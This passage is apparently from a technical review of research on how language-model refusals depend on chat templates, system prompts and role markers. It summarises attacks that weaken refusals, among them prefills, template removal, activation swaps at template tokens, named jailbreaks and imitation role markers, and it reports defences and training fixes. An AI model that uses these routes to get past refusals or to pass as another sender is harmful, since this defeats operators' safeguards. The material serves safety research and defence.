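| Keep the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Say "access granted" only under a secret condition | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
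| Never say a certain phrase (system message) | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Never say a certain phrase (developer message) | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
| Keep a password secret (system message) | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Keep a password secret (developer message) | 100.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The open-weight models generally did worse than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Users got gpt-oss-120b to reveal its system prompt in 16.8% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for o4-mini. A developer who relies on a safety prompt therefore gets weaker protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini.

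The gpt-oss models were about as good as o4-mini at refusing harmful requests, even though they were worse at enforcing the system prompt. OpenAI also inserted known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, into harmful requests and had language models grade the responses. The share of responses without unsafe content ranged from 96.0% to 99.3% for the gpt-oss models and from 97.4% to 99.1% for o4-mini. The difference between the refusal and system prompt results suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate.

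The hierarchy scores measure how consistently a model follows its system message when a user contradicts it, so even a perfect score would not show that the model is safe against operators. If the system message invites harmful answers and the user asks for one, the two messages agree, and the hierarchy gives the model no reason to refuse.

### Limits that outrank every message

Developers can respond to this problem by training models to keep some limits whatever a message says. OpenAI, for instance, trained the gpt-oss models to refuse requests that violate its safety policies, as well as to follow the instruction hierarchy. Those refusals are in the weights, so an operator cannot delete them by editing a message. It is less clear whether an operator can override them with a permissive message, and that depends on what the training examples covered.

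Context distillation teaches a model to behave as if a safety prompt were present when there is none, but it includes no examples in which a system prompt contains opposite instructions. The data would fit equally well with a model that treats its limits as absolute or one that treats them as defaults the system prompt can change. The same gap arises when every refusal example uses the chat template. To favour absolute limits, developers could include conversations in which the system prompt permits something harmful and the correct response is still a refusal.

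The role-play test by Peng and colleagues is directly relevant here because the researchers controlled both the system prompt and the user's message, as an operator would. Compared with no system prompt, the role-play prompt lowered Llama-3's score by only 2.7 points, while Llama 2's safety prompt raised it by 9.3. A model whose limits take priority over the system prompt should accept further restrictions but ignore permission to drop existing ones, which fits these results. However, the 2.7-point drop is small enough to be noise, and the test used only one short, manually written role-play prompt. A determined operator would try many and could tailor each to the request.

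OpenAI's hierarchy tests do not measure how changing the system prompt affects refusals, because the attack always comes in the user message. A suitable test would keep the harmful requests fixed and compare refusal rates with no system prompt, a neutral one and a range of permissive ones, all in the correct template. It would also need harmless requests, to check whether a model that resists permissive prompts has merely become less willing to follow instructions in general.

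Limits that no message can override also hinder legitimate operators. A team that screens hateful posts may need a model to quote and classify them, and a system prompt is the easiest place to explain this. When Llama 2's default prompt caused false refusals, operators could delete it, but to remove overcaution in the weights they would have had to retrain the model or choose another.

Limits that no message can override may still fail against other text, such as a prefill. A prefill is part of the model's own reply, so the ranking of messages by role does not clearly apply to it. Struppek and colleagues' prefills worked on gpt-oss-120b even though the model had been trained both to refuse and to follow that ranking.

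OpenAI considered more than refusals when it assessed the risk of releasing gpt-oss. It assumed that malicious users might retrain the model, which is a stronger intervention than rewriting a system prompt, so it fine-tuned its own versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and chemistry and in cyberattacks. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even these versions did not reach the company's threshold for high risk in either area. OpenAI had also filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats out of the pretraining data. A system prompt cannot make a model reveal knowledge it lacks, so this protection does not depend on who writes the messages. But it covers only a few severe harms, and developers would have to establish it again for each more capable model.

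## Measurements inside the network

Counting refusals in different formats shows that the format matters, but not why. When a model answers a harmful request that arrives without its template, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and still not refused. More training on what counts as harmful would help in the first case but do little in the second. Researchers can distinguish the two cases in an open-weight model by reading and changing its activations.

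### Reading and swapping activations

The models in these experiments are transformers, which update each token's activations layer by layer. In each layer, parallel attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the result at each token separately. The final activations at the last input token determine the probabilities for the first token of the reply.

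Information flows only forwards through the text. The markers before a request therefore carry no information about it, but the markers after it can.

A linear probe can show that a signal is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a model's activations include two numbers, a and b. Both are 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the model's refusal score is 4a − 2. A probe could identify harmful requests perfectly from b, although b has no effect on refusals.

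To find out what the model uses, researchers apply *activation patching*. They save some activations from a run on a harmless request and insert them while the model processes a harmful one. In the toy model, replacing b leaves the refusal score at 2. Replacing a lowers it to −2, the score of a harmless request, and so closes 100% of the gap between the two unpatched runs.

Researchers can also *steer* a model by strengthening or removing a signal in its activations. They often find the signal's direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations for any request makes them more like those for harmful requests.

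### The tokens between request and reply

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that chat models base their safety decisions mainly on information gathered at the template tokens between the request and the reply, a pattern they call *template-anchored safety alignment*. The template tokens here are the marker that closes the user's message and, where the format has one, the assistant header. The researchers tested six chat models with two to nine billion parameters: two Gemma 2 models, Llama-2 7B, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

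The first measurement was of how much attention each head gave to the request and to the template tokens when the model was about to reply. In all six models, a minority of heads shifted their attention strongly from the request to the template when the request was harmful. One head in Llama-3 8B, for example, focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request but on the word "assistant" in the header for a harmful one.

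This is weak evidence by itself. Each head distributes a fixed total of attention, so attention that leaves the request must go to other tokens, and the template tokens are an obvious place. Attention weights also do not show what effect the information has.

The swapping test is more informative. While the model processed a harmful request, Leong and colleagues replaced what its attention heads read from one region of the input with the corresponding information from a harmless run. They started with the most influential heads and added the rest in order of influence, leaving the last token out of the swap. They used a probe to score how far the activations at that token pointed towards compliance. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy on average.

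Replacing information from the template tokens in a small number of attention heads was enough to move the score a long way towards compliance. Replacing information from the request in the same heads had little effect, and in most of the models a large difference between the two remained as more heads were added.

These models do take the request into account. The template tokens are the same in every conversation, so anything at their positions that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one must have come from the request. The tokens seem to collect information about the request in earlier layers and pass it to the point where the reply begins. The swap shows that the model relies on this route when it is available.

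Leong and colleagues then kept the swap in place while the models wrote full replies to HarmBench requests, and used a classifier to judge whether each model complied. The swap raised compliance about as much as three established jailbreak methods, and sometimes more. It was notably more effective than those methods on the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted them fairly well. The requests were unchanged throughout, so false information at a few template tokens can override the content of a request.

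Ordinary jailbreaks also seem to disturb processing at the template tokens. In Llama-3 8B, a probe there detected less harm when a jailbreak succeeded. When a jailbreak failed, the harm signal started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of an undisguised harmful request.

### Detaching the decision from the template

If refusals depend too much on one region, a model might be safer if it also checked for harm elsewhere. Leong and colleagues found that probes trained on the template tokens could also recognise harmful text in the first 50 tokens of a reply, at least in the middle layers. They used this to monitor the reply as the model wrote it. At each token, with activations h and harm direction d, they applied the rule

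h ← h + αd if h · d > λ

where λ sets how strong the harm signal must be to trigger the rule and α sets how much to amplify it. Once the signal passes the threshold, the addition pushes the model towards a refusal.

The table shows how often three jailbreak methods succeeded with and without this rule.

| Model | Jailbreak method | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM (a fixed prompt) | 89.3% | 0.0% |
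| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG (an automatically generated suffix) | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR (repeated rewriting by another model) | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The large gains show that information about harm is available during the reply even when the model does not act on it. But the rule is extra software that runs alongside the model, so a local operator can leave it out. It does not change the weights or any dependence on the template that the model has learned. Leong and colleagues present the rule as a proof of concept and suggest that a robust solution would need changes to training. They do not claim that every safety-trained model has the problem.

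### Recognising harm and refusing

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may be detecting harm or the coming refusal, because the two usually occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two signals by examining harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. A question about how to kill the lights in a room, for example, is harmless but can look dangerous.

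They studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last token of the request and the last template token before the reply. At each, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then gave each exceptional request the score

s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

where h stands for its activations, μ₁ for the average of the refused harmful requests, μ₀ for the average of the answered harmless ones, and cos for the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score puts the request closer to the refused harmful group.

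At the last token of the request, the model's internal representations of the exceptions clustered mostly by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model later answered still resembled the other harmful ones. At the last template token, the representations clustered by whether the model refused the request. These models therefore often represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

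The result at the last template token is unsurprising. The model predicts the first word of its reply there, so the activations have to reflect whether that word will begin a refusal. The same would be true of any token in that position. The grouping at the end of the request is more interesting, because a model does not have to record harm there separately from its response.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the harm and refusal signals differently. They added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reversed the usual link between harm and refusal, because the model now had to answer agreeably when it recognised harm. Steering harmless requests along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering them along the refusal direction mostly left it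 at "No". The harm direction therefore changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made it more likely to say no.

The harm signal leads to refusal more often in some models than in others. Without the added question, steering along the harm direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harm direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. These two models can have a strong harm signal that only partly determines what they do.

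Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm signal at the end of the request hardly changed. This makes the signal promising as a detector, though its detection rate varies with the type of jailbreak. In Qwen2, it identified 75.0% of the successful jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. For jailbreaks that put the request inside a prewritten scenario, it identified only 53.5%, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard 3. Some jailbreaks seem to make the model internally classify the request as harmless, and a detector that relies on that classification will miss many of them.

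### Refusals before post-training

If models already recognise harm and sometimes refuse before post-training, refusals have a source that does not depend on the final chat template. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, while the chat models trained from them refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests. The scoring used phrase matching, which may have missed some less conventional refusals by the base models.

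These rates are higher than earlier base-model results might suggest, but the base models received the requests in a conversation format. The base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B received the full chat template of its chat version. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense in its chat version's template, so it received a slightly altered one with the speaker labels "user:" and "assistant:". LLaMA 1 7B received plain "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:" labels, without the system prompt that its chat version, Vicuna, normally has. All three formats therefore indicated that an assistant's answer came next. The 48% refusal rate shows that refusals do not require safety training in a template, but not that base models refuse without a conversation format.

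A follow-up check in the comments suggests that the format has a large effect on refusals. Pythia 12B, an older base model with documented training data and no chat training, refused 13% of harmful requests with only plain speaker labels. With Vicuna's system prompt added, it refused 100%, although in many of these refusals it said that it did not understand or could not help. Vicuna's prompt makes clear that an AI is answering but contains no safety instructions, so the result fits the account in which the format makes a particular character likely to speak.

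The source of the base models' refusals is less clear. Readers pointed out that developers filter modern pretraining data and sometimes add examples of instructions and answers, so a recent base model may already have been trained on something like post-training data. Gemma 2's developers, for instance, removed unsafe text from its pretraining data. LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but usually in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations.

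The experiment also tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way internally. It used a method that Arditi and colleagues had developed for chat models, which derives a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, here 32 pairs. Adding the chat model's direction to the activations of its base model raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%. To remove the direction instead, one subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it,

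h′ = h − (h · r)r

where r is the direction scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the rest of h is unaffected.

Removing the direction eliminated nearly all refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, so post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed in these two models. In LLaMA 1, removing the direction did not stop the refusals. Removing Vicuna's own direction stopped its refusals, but removing LLaMA 1's direction from Vicuna did not, so post-training probably added something new in that case. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, which could explain part of the difference.

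Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied the same change in 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They measured how far a model's activations favour refusal at any point in the network with

E = log(P_refuse / P_comply)

where P_refuse is the total probability that the activations would give to words typical of refusals, and P_comply the total for words typical of compliance. If these are 60% and 15%, E is log 4, or about 1.4. The change in E across an update shows how much that update pushes the model towards refusing. Subtracting the same change for harmless requests leaves the push that is specific to harm.

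Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and post-training did not systematically make it easier to detect. Instead, it mostly trained the models to act on information already present in them. In all 18 pairs, the MLP updates pushed more strongly towards refusal after post-training. This push also moved towards the end of the network, where the last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 64% of the positive push, up from 23%.

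The post-trained models received their chat templates, but the base models did not necessarily receive the same input, so the comparison partly mixes the effects of format and training. Weng and colleagues repeated the comparison with identical inputs in six model pairs. The stronger push towards refusal remained in all six, but its distribution across the layers varied.

They also followed six Qwen models through their reasoning. Harm remained detectable throughout, but the push towards refusal stayed weak until the point in the format just before the final answer, where it rose steeply. The same happened with reasoning switched off. This helps explain why, in the tests by Struppek and colleagues, many models wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer.

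### Inserting the header partway through a reply

Zhang and colleagues examined the same gap between detecting harm and refusing after a reply has begun. On AdvBench, starting the reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals from about 100% to under 10% in the open-weight models they tested, including gpt-oss. Inserting the assistant header again brought refusals back in most of these models, as it had in Claude Sonnet 4. They turned this effect into a defence called Any-Depth Alignment. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply and shows the refusal instead.

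In a faster version, a linear probe reads the activations at one header token, and the software stops the reply if the probe detects harm. The model writes nothing after the header. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, with a stopped reply counted as a "refusal" for the probe.

| Source of the requests | No defence | Refusal after a new header | Probe on the header |
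|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 90.8% | 100.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 93.6% | 100.0% |

Probes on the header tokens distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out examples, across several model families. Probes on the last token of the reply were consistently less accurate. Almost any part of the header worked well, including the word "assistant" alone, but an inserted line break was less useful. A plausible reason is that a token in the middle of a reply has to carry information about the next word, whereas a header token has little else to represent. Weng and colleagues found a similar pattern during reasoning, where harm was harder to detect in the middle of the text than at the boundaries between parts of the format.

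The probes could also have achieved high accuracy by learning to recognise one model's writing style. According to the appendix, the harmful training replies came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply, while the harmless ones came from public collections. Some of the results count against this explanation. The probes also stopped replies that Gemma 2 itself wrote in response to jailbreaks, reducing the jailbreaks' success rate from over 50% to 2%, and wrongly stopped only 0.4% of replies to harmless requests that contained alarming words. Style alone would not explain why the same training data gave better results at header tokens than at the end of the reply.

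The experiments support both sides of the debate about format dependence. A model that is already writing a harmful answer still has information about the harm in its activations, so a supplied opening does not erase what the model has learned. This persistent signal supports the view that refusals will generalise. But the model does not normally act on that information until the header appears again, and this need for a few template tokens supports the view that the model depends on its format.

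In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe detected harm in the model's replies almost perfectly, but a new header produced refusals much less reliably than in other models. So even when a probe can detect harm from the header, the header may not make the model refuse.

The defence suits models that run on someone else's server, since a local operator can switch it off, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

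### When the header is never present

All of these swapping and steering experiments on chat models included the header, either in its normal place or inserted later. Swapping in information from a harmless request makes the header tokens carry false information about the actual request, but it doesn't remove them. Without the header, the first token of the reply directly follows the last token of the request, and the model might use the harm signal there in some other way.

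A simpler test by Zhao and colleagues gives some idea of how often that happens. They kept the markers before the request but removed all template tokens after it, then used phrase matching to count refusals of AdvBench requests.

| Model | Full template | No template tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

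All three models still refused most of the requests, so refusals cannot depend entirely on the missing tokens. When Jiang and colleagues removed the whole template in ChatBug, Llama-2 refused about 83% of the AdvBench requests and Llama-3 about 35%. The two studies may have used different refusal phrases and settings, but the comparison suggests that removing the tokens after the request accounts for nearly all of Llama-2's drop in refusals and only a little over half of Llama-3's. Llama-3's refusals apparently also depend on the markers before the request.

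A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so removing the tokens after a request cannot change the activations within it. The harm signal that Zhao and colleagues found at the request's last token is therefore just as strong without the later tokens. Llama-3 must have refused less often in this test because of how it used that signal. In some of the cases where it no longer refused, it may have continued the user's message instead of giving a harmful answer.

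This reasoning doesn't hold when an operator sends bare text, because removing the markers before the request changes the activations at every token that follows. The harm signal could become weaker, and probes trained on conversations with a template may no longer read it correctly. To find out, researchers would have to measure the signal in bare requests and compare those a model refuses with those it answers. An equally strong signal in both groups would suggest that the model recognises the harm in the requests it answers but fails to act on it, while a weaker signal in the answered requests would suggest that it partly fails to recognise the harm.

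## Training experiments that vary the format

Tests on a finished model can show that its refusals weaken without the template, but not that the training format is the reason. To test whether it is, researchers have to change the format of the training examples and keep the rest of the data the same.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added the sentence "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reply in a set of safety examples. Models trained on these replies refused more harmless requests than models trained on the same replies without the sentence. A model can apparently learn to associate a fixed element of its training examples with refusing, even when that element has nothing to do with safety. The experiment is only an analogy for chat templates, because the added sentence was part of the reply, while a template's markers surround the messages.

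### Harmless fine-tuning in different templates

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this effect depends on the template. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using one template at a time, and then tested each trained model with every template.

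The simplest template, here called "bare chat", puts only Llama 2's usual markers around the request. "Alpaca" adds the standard introductory wording of an early instruction-trained model. The other three each add a safety measure: Llama 2's safety prompt, reminders before and after the request, or an example of a harmful request with a safe response.

The table gives attack success rates on 400 direct harmful requests from categories in which fine-tuned models tend to fail. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

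| Training template | Tested in bare chat | Tested in Alpaca | Tested with safety prompt | Tested with reminders | Tested with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% |
| Alpaca | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% | 0.83% | 1.25% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% | 6.92% | 1.58% |
| Reminders | 12.42% | 40.25% | 10.08% | 21.50% | 3.08% |
| Example | 19.17% | 30.25% | 5.33% | 3.00% | 27.58% |

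Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to 2.75% of the requests in bare chat, 4.75% in Alpaca and under 1% with the safety prompt. In four of the five columns, the rate is highest where the training and test templates match. Including the safety prompt in training made the prompt much less effective at test time. A model trained and tested with the prompt gave harmful responses to 18.08% of the requests, compared with 1.08% for a model trained without the prompt but tested with it.

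Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, which means fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use. The mismatch lowered the mathematics score only slightly. Tested with the safety prompt, the model trained without it solved 30.00% of the problems, and the model trained with it solved 33.51%. Stopping the training early worked less well, because when training and testing used the same template, the harm rate and the mathematics score generally rose together.

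One possible explanation is that every mathematics example in the matched condition pairs the safety prompt with immediate cooperation, so the model may learn that the prompt makes no difference to how it should respond. This does not seem to depend on the prompt's exact words, because models trained with one safety prompt and tested with another also lost a noticeable amount of safety. However, this explanation can't account for the whole table. The model trained in bare chat did worse in Alpaca (20.50%) than in its own template (11.00%), so some templates are weaker whatever the training. Lyu and colleagues describe their understanding of the method as quite limited.

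The pattern held for GPT-3.5, where the rate was 27.00% with the matched safety prompt and 4.50% with the mismatched one. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a general instruction set, the rates were 21.50% and 2.50%. After fine-tuning on medical conversations, they were 3.75% and 1.50%, so the benefit of a mismatched prompt depends on how much harm the fine-tuning does.

### What carries over between templates

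These experiments vary the format of harmless examples. Lyu and colleagues also added refusals to the mathematics data, using 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses in the same template as the mathematics problems. This experiment bears more directly on how refusal training generalises.

The refusals carried over well to a template not used in training. When all the training used bare chat, adding refusal examples cut the success rate in the Alpaca template from 20.50% to 3.50%. When it all used the safety prompt, the rate there fell from 18.92% to zero. But all three chat templates in this experiment use the same role markers and differ only in the surrounding text, and the results with refusal examples come from single training runs.

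Refusal examples were less effective against requests that did not resemble them. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful instruction. The original model answered at most 4% of them harmfully. After fine-tuning with refusal examples and the same template throughout, the rate was 12% to 14%. It was 4% when the model was trained in bare chat and tested with the safety prompt, so changing the template between training and testing still helped on these requests.

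Lyu and colleagues also tested models on AdvBench in a plain-text template without Llama 2's markers. The original model gave a harmful response to one of the 520 requests in each format. After mathematics training in bare chat, the rate was 0.26% with the markers and 3.53% in plain text. The harmless fine-tuning thus created a difference between formats that this test did not detect in the original model. The plain-text rate is still low, but it suggests that an operator who downloads a fine-tuned copy should not assume it refuses as consistently outside the template as the original did.

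### Refusal examples in altered formats

If refusals weaken without the template because the training data contain no examples without it, adding some should help. In ChatBug, Jiang and colleagues tried this with Vicuna, the model their attacks affected most on average. They took 60% of the AdvBench instructions, altered the format or supplied the start of the reply, and paired each result with a standard refusal. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and tested it on other AdvBench instructions.

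Each cell gives two attack success rates, one measured by phrase matching and one by the judge model. The generic prefill is the same for every request, while the tailored one repeats the topic of the request. MT-Bench tests conversation and instruction-following, and higher scores indicate more helpful models.

| Training | No template | ChatML | Generic prefill | Tailored prefill | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
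| None | 90.6% / 40.4% | 52.3% / 37.9% | 98.5% / 89.4% | 90.4% / 88.5% | 6.28 |
| 5 epochs | 1.3% / 2.6% | 35.3% / 33.3% | 26.3% / 23.1% | 5.1% / 30.8% | 6.15 |
| 20 epochs | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.9% / 1.9% | 5.8% / 6.4% | 6.02 |

After five epochs (passes through the training data), Vicuna refused almost all requests sent without a template but still failed to refuse about a third of those in ChatML. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the training examples covered every altered format, so it is unclear whether the model learned ChatML slowly or had to generalise to it from other formats.

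After 20 epochs, neither format change produced a harmful response. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from gaps in training rather than an inability to refuse without markers. It does not show that the model would refuse in a new format, because the test used the same kinds of attack as the training. The sample was also small. Jiang and colleagues describe it as 40% of the instructions, or 208, but the percentages in the table fit a sample of 156. With no harmful responses in 156 attempts, the true rate could still be about 2%.

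They consider the fall in MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 6.02 significant, equivalent to dropping from the level of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to below that of the 7-billion-parameter one. In further runs, they mixed harmless examples into the training data, and scores ranged from 5.26 to 6.36. Training on altered formats therefore does not always lower the score, and the original drop is small compared with the variation between training settings.

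The mixed runs raise more doubt about the main result. Without a template, the success rate stayed at 0.6% by phrase matching, but with ChatML it was between 28.9% and 89.5%. None of the mixtures matched the complete protection of the 20-epoch run. One possible reason is that a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse anything in an unfamiliar format, rather than learning to recognise harm without its template. The models in *Refuse without Refusal* seem to have associated a neutral sentence with refusing in a similar way. Sending harmless questions in ChatML and with no template would show whether this happened, but the experiment tested only harmful requests in those formats.

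### Refusals that begin partway through a reply

A prefill works with the template intact, so refusal examples without markers do not address it directly. Qi and colleagues varied where in the reply the refusal begins. Each of their 256 safety examples consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the cases, the model learns to refuse immediately. In the other half, the refusal comes after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, with the number chosen at random.

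The training minimises

0.2 · E[−log p(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + 0.8 · E[−log p(y | z)]

where E denotes an average over examples, z is an ordinary instruction and y is the original model's own response to it. The first term makes the refusal more likely after a harmful opening. The second keeps the model's responses to harmless instructions close to what they were, which reduces the risk that it simply refuses more of everything.

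Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had Meta's safety training. The table shows how often a prefill then led to an answer that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model also became more resistant to attacks that the examples did not imitate. Automatically optimised suffixes succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%, and an attack that varies the settings for choosing the next token succeeded on 11.3% of requests in another set, down from 54.9%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

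The longest prefill in this test was 40 tokens, well within the 100 covered in training, so the results do not show how far the protection extends beyond the depths used in training. Qi and colleagues also kept the template throughout. In ordinary training a refusal directly follows the assistant header, but in half of these training examples up to 100 other tokens come between them. This could also make refusals less dependent on the header, and testing the trained model without a template would show whether it does.

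*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reached a similar goal without any examples of interrupted answers. Its method trains on pairs of safe and unsafe responses and starts with the pairs that the model finds easiest. To measure difficulty, the researchers let the untrained model answer each request and calculated

m = cos(ŷ, y₊) − cos(ŷ, y₋)

where ŷ stands for a numerical summary of the model's answer, and y₊ and y₋ for those of the safe and unsafe responses. If the answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, m is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. Training runs through three stages of increasing difficulty, and harder pairs gradually become available within each stage.

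This schedule produced the stronger suppression of later unsafe tokens described earlier. Prefills also became less effective, as the next table shows. Each model started with its safeguards removed, so all its final safety behaviour came from this training.

| Model | Safeguards removed | Standard training | Staged schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
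| Yi-1.5 9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

The training method penalises a model for moving too far from a reference model. Besides ordering the examples, the schedule replaces this reference with the latest version of the model after each stage. This lets the model move further from its starting point, which could account for some of the greater suppression. Prefill success rates were 24.9% to 43.0% with the new references but no gradual introduction of pairs within stages, and 19.6% to 44.6% with gradual introduction but a fixed reference, so both parts seem to help.

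Prefills still succeeded far more often on these models than on Qi and colleagues' model. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two sets of figures come from different models, prefills and judges. Still, training a model to recover from a harmful opening would plausibly protect it better than a general improvement in safety training. The schedule is less direct evidence about format dependence than the other experiments, because it leaves the conversation format unchanged.

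### Protection against one cue at a time

Training on one altered format may leave a model vulnerable to others. Edelman and colleagues studied this problem for role recognition, where the misleading cues are wording and imitation markers. They built a small artificial version of the usual training process so they could control which cues were available at each stage.

The model is a two-layer transformer, and its "conversations" consist of meaningless tokens. User messages and tool results draw on the same vocabulary with different frequencies, and the assistant should respond differently to each. In the first stage, 90% of the conversations have no separators, and the other 10% use ordinary tokens as separators and role labels. This imitates pretraining text, which includes some labelled dialogue but no special tokens. In the second stage, all the conversations have special tokens. The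 third stage adds tool results that use the user's token frequencies, with the correct response as the target.

After the second stage, the model handled ordinary conversations almost perfectly and ignored imitation markers. But it failed when a tool result resembled a user message, because it identified the sender mainly from nearby content. The third stage fixed this weakness, and the model now relied on role labels instead of content. However, it also began accepting imitation markers as readily as real ones. Attacks that combined false wording with imitation markers worked both before and after the third stage.

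The third stage contained no imitation markers, so it did not train the model to reject them. The first stage had made such markers useful, because its only separators were ordinary tokens. A developer who tested this model only against misleading wording would conclude that the extra training had worked.

Edelman and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Qwen3.5-27B, which both cues had completely misled in their attribution test. They fine-tuned one copy on misleading wording and another on imitation markers. Each copy did very well on held-out attacks of the kind it was trained on. The copy trained on imitation markers gained no protection against misleading wording. The copy trained on wording improved only slightly against a few marker styles, reaching at most 36.2% accuracy, and did not improve against imitations of Qwen's own format.

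These experiments concern who sent a message rather than whether a model should refuse it, but they suggest how a developer could misjudge refusal training that omits the template. A model might learn to refuse bare text and still fail with a borrowed template, as Vicuna did in the runs with harmless data. The better test is to leave entire formats out of training and check whether the model still refuses when they are used.

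Lyu and colleagues proposed varying the templates during safety training so that models become less sensitive to them. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies a related idea to reasoning models, training them to rely less on formatting and individual words. It reports an average "template degradation", its measure of sensitivity to formatting, of 3.57, compared with 8.99 for an earlier safety method called RealSafe-R1. The average rate of false refusals fell from 48.67% under standard fine-tuning to 33.67%, so the gain did not come from refusing more often regardless of the request. However, general robustness to formatting changes does not guarantee that a model will still refuse harmful requests when role markers are missing.

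A more decisive experiment would train several copies of one base model on the same refusal examples and vary only how many of the examples use the template. This would show how quickly *a*, the weight on harmful content alone in the earlier toy calculation, rises as more examples omit the template. Including harmless requests in the same mix of formats would keep the model from learning to refuse just because the template is missing.

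### Role information outside the text

Developers can change a model's architecture so that role information does not depend on markers, instead of training the model to interpret them correctly. Edelman and colleagues list three such proposals.

*Role embeddings* add a vector for the sender's role to every token, whereas ordinary markers show the role only at the start of a message. A model normally starts with a vector v(t) for each token t. With role embeddings, it starts with v(t) + u(r), where r is the role that the software has recorded for the message. If a tool returns a web page containing the question "What is the capital of France?", each token of the question carries the vector for "tool", even if the page puts an imitation user marker before the question.

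Another proposal leaves gaps between messages in the position numbers that mark the order of the tokens. If one message ends at position 50, the next might start at 150. A third party who types an imitation marker still cannot create a jump in the numbering. The remaining proposal processes each role's text in a separate stream, so a tool result never enters the sequence that contains the user's messages.

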